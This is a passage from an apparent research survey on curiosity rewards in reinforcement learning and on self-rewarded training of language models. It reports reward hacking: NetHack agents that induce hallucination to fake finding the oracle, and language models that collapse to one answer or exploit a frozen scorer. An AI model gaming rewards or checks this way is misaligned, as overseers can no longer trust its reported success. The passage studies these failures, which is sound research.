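*Curiosity-Critic* starts from the broader goal of reducing the model's total error on everything the agent has seen. Suppose the error on one transition falls from 5 to 3, then to 1 and finally to 0.5 during training. The improvements of 2, 2 and 0.5 add up to 4.5, which is the first error minus the last. A visit is therefore worth the error at the time minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

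The agent can't know the final error, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each training step, the critic learns to predict the error that the updated model makes on the observation it has just seen. The reward is

i = (current error) − (critic's estimate)

Setting the estimate to zero gives the plain prediction-error reward, and replacing it with the error measured after the latest update gives one-step learning progress. The critic also learns about errors that remain because the model is too small, so the agent should stop pursuing those.

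In the test, the agent explored the half-learnable, half-random grid for 35,000 steps, starting on the random side of the border. The table shows the model's average error on the learnable cells at the end, over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent among those cells:

| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (Schmidhuber's first 1991 reward) | 7.11 | about 0% |
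| Random network distillation, sees pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress (Schmidhuber's second) | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None, random movement | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, sees position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic as a lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

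The neural critic's estimate for random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the main model had learned the other half. One-step learning progress did worse than random movement, as expected from the self-testing effect. But random movement is a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls and the learnable half begins next to the starting point.

Time spent in the learnable half doesn't explain the results alone. The paper attributes the visit-count agent's poor score to time wasted on random cells, but that agent spent more time among learnable cells than the random walker did and finished with more than twice the error. The lookup-table agent spent only 32% of its late training among learnable cells and came close to the best score. The order of visits may matter, since a network can forget what it learned in one area while it spends a long stretch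 in another, but the experiment didn't test this.

It is also unclear why the critic beats one-step learning progress by so much. The critic is trained to predict the error after the update, which is the same quantity that one-step learning progress subtracts. If the critic learned to predict it perfectly, both rewards would have the same average for every cell. The advantage must then come from steadier rewards and from the critic applying what it learns in one cell to others in the same row or column.

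The random half of the grid is also an unusually easy kind of noise, because a prediction of 0.5 is wrong by the same amount every time. A lamp that flashes on one step in ten would be harder. The best prediction is 0.1, so the error is 0.9 when the lamp flashes and 0.1 when it doesn't, with an average of 0.18. If the critic estimates 0.18, the positive and negative rewards cancel out on average. But the experimenters set negative rewards to zero, so the agent would receive 0.72 at every flash, or an average of 0.07 per step, for as long as it watched the lamp.

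### Measuring change in the model itself

Blad and colleagues object to using the error at all. An agent sometimes makes no visible progress for a long time in training and then improves abruptly, and its error can rise before it falls. A reward for reducing the error would be zero while the error stayed flat and negative while it rose, so the agent might abandon a task just before improving at it.

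Their reward measures how strongly an observation pushes the model's parameters along directions in which they are already moving:

i = (1/√d) × Σ |gⱼ × mⱼ / sⱼ|

The sum runs over the model's d parameters. For each one, gⱼ is the push from the current observation, mⱼ is a running average of earlier pushes (momentum), and sⱼ corrects for differences in scale. Random pictures push the parameters in a different direction each time, so their effects cancel in the average, while a learnable pattern keeps pushing the same way.

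In a test on photographs with partly random labels, an agent rewarded for prediction error chose the noisiest group far too often, and its model learned more slowly than one trained on evenly chosen groups. With the new reward, the agent chose the groups nearly evenly. But the new reward didn't reward noise less than mastered material. Once learning had levelled off, the agent slightly avoided the group without noise, because both the push and the momentum were close to zero there.

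The next test of the new reward was a chain of rooms with closed doors, where agents received a task reward only at the end. With three or four rooms, a standard prediction-error reward helped. With six, it was hardly better than no curiosity, while the agent with the new reward still reached the goal. Turning around gave the prediction-error agent a deterministic shortcut to reward. It saw only what was in front of it and couldn't predict what a turn would reveal, so it kept turning instead of crossing rooms. Consistent with this explanation, it earned a larger share of its reward from turning, turned more often and moved forward less.

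These results support the claim about unpredictable observations but not the argument about plateaus, which the experiments did not test. The reward also doesn't distinguish useful learning from memorising arbitrary facts.

### Rewarding a change in beliefs

Information gain, also known as Bayesian surprise, compares what the agent believed about the rules of its world before an observation with what it believes afterwards. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner

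expected surprise = information gain + entropy of the noise

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The first toss has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Noise accounts for 0.5 bits, because half the time the coin is fair and its toss has 1 bit of entropy. The remaining 0.31 bits are information about the coin. Once the agent is sure the coin is fair, each toss still carries a full bit of surprise but no information, so the reward for tossing it disappears.

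The calculation requires the agent to track its beliefs about every way the world might work, which is rarely feasible. An earlier approach updates a network with uncertain weights after every transition, which takes a lot of computation. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2022) describes a substitute that takes less. Its model summarises each transition in a hidden variable z, which it estimates first from the current state and action, and again once the outcome is known. The reward is the difference between the two estimates.

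In a noisy Mountain Car much like Hou's, this agent's coverage fell from 92% to 82%, while the coverage of an agent rewarded for prediction errors fell from 92% to 29%. However, the substitute differs slightly from information gain because the variable z describes a single transition rather than the fixed rules of the world. If a model used z to record which random picture had appeared, its estimate would change every time and the agent would keep earning rewards for noise. The formula allows this, although it did not happen in the published tests.

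Elmoznino's team asked whether a pretrained sequence model, which adapts to new data without further training, could supply the reward. They prove that no reward built from a finite number of its predictions equals information gain in every environment. Their best candidate measures how much an observation improves predictions of everything that follows. It works well when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as in many scientific experiments. When the result does depend on the state, the agent also earns reward for observations that merely help to predict the next one. For example, a television might have 30 equally likely channels and show each picture for two frames. The first frame reveals the second, so the agent earns a reward of ln 30, or about 3.4, every time the picture changes. It could keep collecting this reward forever without learning anything about the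 world.

Small differences in how a reward measures changes in belief can also matter. Viteri and colleagues describe a world with four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One choice reveals all four at once. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain is higher for the first choice, at 4 bits to 3. But a reward that adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities gives 1.875 for the first choice and 3 for the second, 1 for each bit, so the agent gets more reward from the choice that reveals less. Even information gain can't guide the agent in their alarm machine if it adds up rewards without discounting, because every policy then collects the same 2 bits.

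Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, reward information gain minus an extra penalty for noise. The agent explores while there is something to learn. Afterwards only the penalty remains, so the agent prefers predictable places and in effect enters the dark room. When they measured information gain from disagreement between several networks, the values were around 10⁻⁷ because the networks had converged on the same answers. The working version instead uses a visit count, restricted to the part of the state that the agent controls.

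Another method, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), learns which states tend to follow each other in time. Its agent covered every cell of a 256 × 256 grid that included a region of random colours, so the noise did not trap it.

### Would these repairs have helped in Alien and Q*bert?

The answers here are inferred from the formulas, not from experiments. The agent in Alien earned reward because its discriminator kept failing to match a delayed sound to the picture. Rewarding the discriminator's improvement instead should end this loop. Once the score for the sound has settled, further crossings would not improve the discriminator on new pairs, so they would earn no reward on average. Subtracting the expected error would have the same effect.

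The one-step version would probably not have worked. Each real pair raises the discriminator's score for the sound a little, and each false pair lowers it again. Dean's team calculated the reward only on real pairs, so the agent would be rewarded for the rises without being penalized for the falls. For example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 would give a reward of 0.04 at every crossing.

Even a well-measured version of the reward might allow a slower reward loop. In the idealised calculation for a game with one beep, the discriminator's error on a beep is 3.93 when beeps fill 1% of steps and 1.79 when they fill 10%. An agent could stop crossing until the discriminator had adjusted to the silence, then cross repeatedly and earn reward as the error fell. The agent would have to give up reward while it waited, so a learning algorithm would be less likely to find this loop than the original one.

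In Q*bert, rewarding learning progress would not have helped, because the discriminator quickly learned the sound of a hop and then had no error left to reduce. The agent needed something else to learn about, such as the changing picture. Mazzaglia and colleagues' agent learned from images alone, and in Q*bert it beat the prediction-error agents in their comparison by a large margin. In Space Invaders, a learning-progress reward would stop rewarding the agent for the repeating beat, but it would still not reward dodging or shooting unless those actions improved the discriminator.

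## What happens when a curiosity reward is added to a task reward?

Designers usually want an agent to do a particular job, so they add the curiosity reward to a task reward instead of using it alone. An agent in a reward loop earns no task reward, which gives it a reason to avoid loops. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on the size of the two rewards, the distance to the goal and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

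### When a loop beats the goal

Suppose a goal worth R is T steps away, and a reward loop close at hand pays an intrinsic reward of i at every step, with weight β. Ignoring any bonus that the agent earns on the way to the goal, the loop is the better policy if

β × i / (1 − γ) > γᵀ × R

Suppose the goal gives a reward of R = 1 and is T = 200 steps away, the discount factor is γ = 0.99, and the curiosity reward has weight β = 0.01. Let each step of the loop give a curiosity reward of i = 0.69, the idealised value for a sound that a discriminator can't match to the picture. The loop is then worth 0.69 and the goal 0.13. Each step of the loop adds only 0.0069 before discounting, but these rewards start immediately and never stop, while the goal's single reward arrives after discounting has removed 87% of its value. With these numbers, the loop beats any goal that is 37 or more steps away. Even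 if the agent could reach the goal first and then continue the loop there, doing so would be worth only 0.23.

A more far-sighted agent does worse, because with γ at 0.999 the goal is worth 0.82 and the loop is worth 6.9. In the original example, lowering β below 0.0019 would make the goal worth more than the loop, but a smaller bonus also gives less guidance to an agent that hasn't found the goal yet. The right β depends on R and T, and a designer who needs a curiosity reward often doesn't know T.

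In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small game in which the curiosity bonus conflicts with the task reward. The agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at a spot at the top of the map, but it sees only a small area around itself. In a corridor at the bottom, red dots appear in new places at the start of each episode, so random network distillation keeps giving the agent a bonus for seeing them. Agents trained with the bonus were distracted by the dots and scored lower than agents trained on the task reward alone.

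Chen's team also compared the two kinds of agent on 61 Atari games. A run with the bonus had a 49% chance of beating a run without it (confidence interval 46% to 52%). The effect varied widely between games, and the bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in James Bond. Hwang's team found that the bonus for the opening screen of James Bond grew back during training, which may partly explain the harm. When Chen's team tried several fixed weights for the bonus on a selection of games, no weight helped in all of them. Making the curiosity bonus about as large as the task reward raised scores in James Bond and lowered them in Yars' Revenge.

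### Turning the bonus down over time

The simplest defence is to shrink β during training, so that the agent explores first and concentrates on the task later. In Chen's Atari tests, a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule did better than a constant one.

The schedule has to fit the task, however. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a schedule in Montezuma's Revenge that reduced the bonus in equal steps until it reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but as the bonus approached zero, their scores dropped rapidly and never recovered. They probably still needed the bonus to keep them moving from one reward to the next, because rewards in this game are so far apart.

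The good start may have been an accident. Forbes and colleagues suspect that the standard weight is too high for this game and that the shrinking bonus passed through better values as it fell to zero. Another of their methods also learned faster when they halved the weight, which supports this explanation.

### Separate value estimates

Many learning algorithms train a network to estimate the return an agent can expect from its current situation, then reinforce actions that turn out better than this estimate. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues trained separate estimates for the task reward and the curiosity reward, then added them. Having separate estimates lets designers treat the two rewards differently.

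Designers can, for example, use separate discount factors for the task and curiosity rewards. Burda's team got better results in Montezuma's Revenge with a higher discount factor for the task reward, while a higher one for curiosity hurt exploration. In the loop example, raising only the goal's discount factor to 0.999 makes the goal worth 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the loop. The goal is now the better choice from up to 370 steps away, instead of 36. But the agent still maximises the sum of the two rewards, so it would again choose the loop if the loop's reward were doubled.

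Designers can also treat the end of a game differently for each reward. Burda and colleagues let curiosity returns continue past a game over, because an agent that expects no further reward after dying may avoid a risky jump to an unexplored room. They stopped task returns at a game over. Otherwise, an agent could have collected some points near the start, deliberately ended the game, and repeated this loop forever.

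When the curiosity reward continued past a game over, agents found more rooms, but their average scores stayed about the same. When both rewards stopped at a game over, agents with a separate value estimate for each reward did slightly worse than agents with a single estimate. Separate estimates therefore help by allowing different rules for each reward, and they do not by themselves protect an agent from loops.

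### Using curiosity only while it costs nothing

Chen and colleagues try to balance the curiosity and task rewards automatically. They start from the condition that curiosity must never reduce the agent's task reward. Among the policies that earn the most task reward, the agent should choose the one with the highest combined reward.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the most task reward possible. The method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), therefore trains two policies. One maximises the task reward alone, and the other maximises

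(1 + α) × task reward + curiosity reward

When the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, the program raises α. When it earns more, the program lowers α, which gives curiosity more influence. In the loop example, the goal becomes the better choice once α exceeds about 4.2.

In the game with the red dots, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, while the agent was exploring. It levelled off when the agent found the goal, then rose after about a million steps. The agent scored higher than agents trained on the task reward alone or on a fixed mixture.

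On the Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of beating an agent without curiosity, compared with 49% for the ordinary bonus. It also had a 59% chance of beating the shrinking bonus. The best balance between curiosity and the task reward changed differently from game to game. In most games α rose during training, but in Carnival it fell near the end, giving curiosity more weight, and the score jumped at the same time. A fixed schedule for shrinking the bonus would have reduced curiosity just when it was useful. On the games where the ordinary bonus already helped, EIPO did at least as well as the best fixed mixture, although the scores varied too much to show that it was better.

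EIPO's update rule implies a weakness that Chen's team did not test for. The rule compares the mixed policy with the best task-only policy found in training, which may be far from the best possible one. If neither policy has ever reached the goal, both earn zero, so the condition appears satisfied and α does not change. The agent can then stay in a reward loop indefinitely. EIPO helps least on tasks where the goal is hardest to find, because it protects task reward that the agent already knows how to get.

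The gains may also depend on the type of curiosity reward. When Chen and colleagues replaced random network distillation with a prediction-error reward, the gains were less consistent. They could not tell whether this reward was worse or whether the method needed different settings for it.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Another defence changes the form of the bonus so that no loop can earn anything. It comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that earned extra reward for moving towards its goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

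In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which could be higher for states nearer the goal. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that Φ is 0 far from the goal and 10 near it, and that γ is 0.99. Moving closer gives a reward of 0.99 × 10 − 0, or 9.9. Moving away again gives −10 one step later, which is −9.9 after discounting, so the total reward for the round trip is 0.

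The same cancellation happens on any path. Adding up the discounted rewards from a starting state s₀ gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains in the long run, and the agent can't change where it started. Every policy therefore gets the same total from shaping, and the policies that were best for the task reward alone are still best. If episodes end, the designer also has to set the final potential to zero, or the agent could gain by ending in a state with a high potential.

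The theorem doesn't cover curiosity rewards because it requires a potential that depends only on the state. A novelty bonus also depends on history, since the bonus for the same room shrinks as the room becomes familiar. An ordinary bonus also rewards the agent for entering a room without subtracting anything when the agent leaves.

### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the idea to rewards of this kind. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), pays the curiosity reward as usual until the last step of an episode and then takes it all back. If F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on are the bonuses and the episode has N steps, the final deduction is

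(F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …) / γᴺ⁻¹

Dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ makes up for the discounting of the last step, so the bonuses and the deduction cancel exactly. Any future bonus will also be cancelled at the end, so the bonuses give the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. This holds for prediction error and random network distillation, but generally not for empowerment.

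A perfect planner would ignore such a bonus because it is deducted at the end of the episode. Real learning algorithms respond to the immediate bonus long before they learn about the deduction, and the method can help only because of this delay, which Forbes and colleagues intend. Their guarantee therefore describes the end of training, while the benefit comes earlier, before the agent has learned that the bonus is worthless.

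An agent that receives constant bonuses followed by a large deduction can also learn that the end of an episode is bad, even when the goal is there. The researchers therefore made a "normalised" version that first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, which keeps the expected deduction near zero.

A later version lets the designer choose a delay of D steps, and a deduction cancels each bonus D steps after the agent receives it. A delay of 0 cancels the bonus immediately, and a very long delay gives the original method.

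The main test was DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. Each episode lasted at most 640 steps. The bonus for visiting a square was α/n, where n was the number of times the agent had visited that square in the episode and α was the weight of the bonus.

This bonus can reward an agent for dawdling. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting for one step on a newly entered square earns a bonus of 0.0125, while reaching the goal one step later lowers the value of the goal reward by at most 0.005. The agent benefits from staying on the square for up to three extra steps. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the same wait earns only 0.0025 and lowers the value of the goal reward by up to 0.01, so the agent should keep moving.

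The results fit this calculation. At the weaker setting, agents with an ordinary bonus took 37.3 steps to finish, compared with 35.9 for agents without one, and they learned in half the time. At the stronger setting the differences were much larger:

| Curiosity reward | Average steps per episode | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | did not learn the task |
| Ordinary bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
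| Taken back at the end | 634.7 | did not learn the task |
| Taken back at the end, normalised | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Taken back after 10 steps, normalised | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| Taken back after 1 step, normalised | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

Taking the bonus back after 10 steps nearly eliminated the dawdling and made learning five times faster. The unnormalised version failed, so the method's success depends heavily on details that the theorem doesn't cover. The reported spread is between 16 copies of the game that ran in parallel, so it is a poor guide to how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

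They also used a cliff-walking game where the shortest path takes 13 steps and the agent needs no curiosity. An agent without a bonus found this path after about 500 episodes. Agents using random network distillation needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. The normalised methods learned about as fast as the agent without a bonus. The researchers had to make the copying network learn very slowly, because otherwise the bonus might have faded to zero and stopped distracting the agent.

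### A guarantee that didn't help

In 2025 Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge. The PBIM agents never scored a point, and almost immediately settled on standing still at every step.

The cause was the division by γᴺ⁻¹. In DoorKey, with γ = 0.995 and the longest possible episode, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a final deduction of about 25. In Montezuma's Revenge, an episode can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the same bonus leads to a deduction of more than 10¹⁹. The learning algorithm could not handle numbers that large. The best policy for the altered reward was still the best policy for the game, as the theorem guarantees, but the agent could not learn it.

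Shorter delays worked better, and a one-step delay worked best of those tested. But even agents with the one-step delay scored significantly lower than agents with an ordinary, unprotected bonus.

The researchers' new method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the curiosity bonus only where the bonus would alter the agent's choice. It estimates the value of the task reward and the curiosity reward separately. Suppose the agent can expect 5 from the task and 2 from curiosity under its current policy, a total of 7. Another action would bring 4 from each, a total of 8. This action is worse for the task, so the program reduces its bonus by slightly more than 1, which brings the total just below 7. If the action brought only 2.5 from curiosity, its total would be 6.5 and the program would leave its bonus unchanged. For actions at least as good for the task, the program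 raises the bonus where necessary.

Unlike the earlier methods, this one works even when the agent's actions change the total curiosity reward. It also works without a fixed end to the episode. But it depends on good estimates of the task reward, which an agent in Montezuma's Revenge lacks until it has scored some points. The most successful version therefore phases in the corrections during training. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038). The evidence is modest because the researchers tried several versions on a single game. Still, this is the only method in their comparison that both preserves the best policy in theory and beat the ordinary bonus.

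### An agent that hallucinated its goal

All these defences protect the task reward from the curiosity reward, on the assumption that the task reward is correct. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found a case where an intrinsic reward helped an agent exploit a flaw in the task reward.

Their agents played NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game sometimes displays a short message, such as "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from earlier games and showed pairs of them to Llama 2, a language model, which chose the message that suggested better progress or declined to choose. They then trained a reward model r to give higher values to the messages that Llama 2 preferred. The agent's intrinsic reward for a message m was

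i = r(m) / N(m)³

where N(m) is the number of times the message had appeared in that episode. Messages in the lower half of the reward model's ratings earned nothing.

Unlike most curiosity rewards, this one comes from a language model's knowledge of the game, which stays fixed while the agent learns. It still encourages exploration, because Llama 2 favoured messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages.

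Dividing the reward by N³ limits repetition. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the first reward, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. However often the message appears in an episode, its total reward never exceeds about 1.2 times the first. When the researchers removed the division, the agents got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, and the agents kept trying to use these objects although the set-up gave them no actions for this.

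With the division in place, agents that received only the intrinsic reward earned a higher game score than agents trained directly on the score. Combining the two rewards raised the score further.

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon. Agents earned 50 points for finding the oracle and nothing for anything else. Agents with only the task reward made no progress, and neither did agents with standard curiosity bonuses. When the researchers combined the task reward with Motif's reward, the success rate reached about 30%.

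When the researchers watched these agents play, however, they saw that the agents almost never left the first level. The agents had learned to survive for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, and then to kill it and eat its corpse. While an agent hallucinates, the game shows monsters as other characters from all over the dungeon. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. Sometimes the monster took on the appearance of the oracle, and the program recorded the task as complete.

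The agent was exploiting the task reward. The program checked whether a nearby character looked like the oracle, but not whether the agent was hallucinating. This flaw existed before anyone added an intrinsic reward, but agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to exploit it. Agents also trained on Motif's reward did, because they learned to fight and stay alive long enough to find a yellow mold. In the sound loop in Alien, by contrast, the agent exploited the curiosity reward itself.

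Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", which they define as misaligned behaviour that emerges from combining rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour when optimised alone. The task reward fits this definition only loosely, because on its own it led to no successful behaviour of any kind. A stronger learning algorithm might have found the hallucination trick with the task reward alone.

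The defences described earlier would probably not have prevented the trick. EIPO would not reduce the influence of the intrinsic reward, because the agent earns plenty of task reward. Potential-based shaping preserves the policies that are best for the task reward, including any that exploit flaws in that reward.

A small change in the instructions to Llama 2 changed the agent's behaviour. The researchers wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, which called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. With the reward from this prompt, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The same change made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the game score. Rewording the prompt isn't a reliable fix, since nobody could have predicted from the two prompts which one would lead to the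 trick.

Klissarov's team also corrected the task reward directly, counting a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents with the combined reward still found the oracle under this rule, but less often than they had appeared to before.

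## Do language models trained on rewards they generate themselves find shortcuts too?

They do. Since 2025 researchers have trained language models to solve mathematics problems using rewards computed from the models' own outputs rather than an answer key. The models usually improve at first, but with longer training many become confident in wrong answers, repeat themselves, or give the same answer to every problem. Motif's reward came from a separate, fixed language model, whereas these methods reward a model according to its own changing behaviour.

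Developers usually train a reasoning model by rewarding it when a program confirms that its answer is correct. This requires problems with known answers, which are expensive to collect. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) adds that superhuman performance will eventually require training on problems that humans can't solve, so the models will have to judge their own work.

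### Three rewards without an answer key

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One family of rewards measures how concentrated these probabilities are.

*Self-certainty.* Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a response for the average over its tokens of

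−(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j. The value is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model concentrates on one of them.

*Low entropy.* The reward is the negative of the next token's entropy, averaged over the response:

Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

A related version uses only the tokens the model actually wrote. If a response y to a problem x has T tokens, its reward is (1/T) × log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gave the whole response.

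With *majority agreement*, the model answers the same problem many times. A response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

None of these formulas uses the correct answer, so a model can score well on each in a trivial way. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each gets a self-certainty of 2.1 and an entropy reward of −0.17. If it raises the first probability to 0.9997 and lowers the others to 0.0001 each, self-certainty rises to 5.5 and the entropy reward to −0.003. The entropy reward can't exceed 0, but self-certainty has no upper limit, so the model can always increase it by becoming more certain. For majority agreement, Shafayat and colleagues point out that one optimal policy is to give the same response to every problem.

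### How a 60% majority becomes unanimous

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what majority agreement does to a single problem. Let p be the share of samples that give the most common answer. If training fully optimises the reward in each round, with a penalty for moving away from the previous round's model, the new share is

p′ = c × p / (c × p + 1 − p)

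where c is a number above 1 that depends on the strength of the penalty. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by c.

Suppose that 60% of the samples agree on a wrong answer, 30% give the correct one, and the rest give other answers. With c = 2, an arbitrary choice for this example, the shares change as follows:

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
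| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 19% |
| 2 | 86% | 11% |
| 5 | 98% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.05% |

The average reward rises from 0.6 to almost 1 while accuracy falls from 30% to almost zero. With rewards from an answer key and the same c, ten rounds would have raised accuracy to 99.8%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, so it takes longer. The proof by He and colleagues also assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that the probability of the model's most likely response converges to 1, whether or not the response is correct.

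The same arithmetic explains why the reward can help. If the answer the model gives 60% of the time is correct, training makes the model give it every time. The method therefore depends on how often the model's most common answers are right before training.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. For each problem the model wrote seven responses, and the program reinforced those with higher self-certainty than the others. The table compares this with other rewards on two mathematics tests and a programming test:

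| Reward during training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Answer key | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Self-certainty gave most of the benefit of an answer key in mathematics and, unlike the answer key, also improved programming.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained the same model on the same problems and tracked its accuracy for longer. These are their MATH500 results with the self-certainty reward:

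| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

Four of the five models ended below their starting point. The exception had already trained on a lot of mathematics. Both entropy rewards made Qwen2.5-3B collapse within 40 updates, but Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% after 80 updates with one of them. The paper's summary that performance falls below the untrained model's is therefore too general.

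The two teams also got different results with Qwen2.5-3B. Zhao and colleagues report that its accuracy stayed near its peak for two passes through the data, or about 117 updates, while Zhang's team saw it fall after 20 updates. Both teams used nearly the same number of responses per problem and the same penalty for moving away from the original model. Differences in training software or other settings may explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause.

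Zhang and colleagues found that much of the early gain came from formatting. The test program counts an answer only if the model puts it in a box. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B gave 260 correct answers in a box and another 31 outside one. After 20 updates it gave 288 in a box and one outside, so its score had risen although it solved two fewer problems. After 40 updates it solved 261. (The paper's text says 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, and the totals for right and wrong answers appear to be swapped.)

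One problem, which asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, shows both the improvement and the decline. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 updates with an entropy reward, it gave the same answer briefly. After 80, it added the terms incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking. With self-certainty as the reward instead, the model's use of words such as "but", "wait" and "check" fell by more than a third over 80 updates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first corrects underconfidence and then causes overconfidence.

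### One answer for every problem

Shafayat's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 problems, and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 answers to each problem. Its accuracy on other tests at first rose as fast as that of a model trained with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the other model's final performance, then collapsed as the reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the self-rewarded model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by unrelated tokens.

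This is a clear reward loop, because the same answer earns the full reward on any problem, so the model can ignore the question. It's also a larger failure than the one in the worked example, where the model converged on a separate answer to each problem, though both maximise the reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that giving the same answer every time is easier to learn than solving hard problems.

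He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, each with its own tuned settings. Performance eventually fell under nearly all the settings they tried, but in different ways. It fell most slowly with self-certainty and majority agreement. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards that average over tokens made responses longer, because the model could raise the average by adding predictable repetition. In an extreme case, Zhao's team found that an entropy reward led Qwen2.5-1.5B to write a single character over and over, whatever the problem.

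With the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, training on majority agreement still collapsed after about 1,000 updates. They see this as a fundamental limit of rewards that come from a model's existing beliefs. The evidence for such a strong conclusion is limited, since their long runs used one small model and the largest model in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters.

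### Frozen scorers and frozen answers

One possible fix is to compute the reward with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so that training can't change the scorer. Whether this worked depended on how the copy was used. When Zhao and colleagues used one to measure self-certainty, the model began exploiting it after about 100 updates. It learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its response. The copy gave this extra text a very high certainty score, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. The model did not fail in this way when the scorer was updated during training.

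Shafayat and colleagues found the reverse for majority agreement. They had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the winning answers, and trained on those. Training was much more stable than with changing votes, and performance was comparable. A likely explanation is that a frozen scorer still assigns a reward to anything the model writes, including text nobody anticipated, whereas a stored list accepts only one answer per problem. Answering 1 every time earns nothing on a problem whose stored answer is 12. The stored answers can still be wrong, but training doesn't change them.

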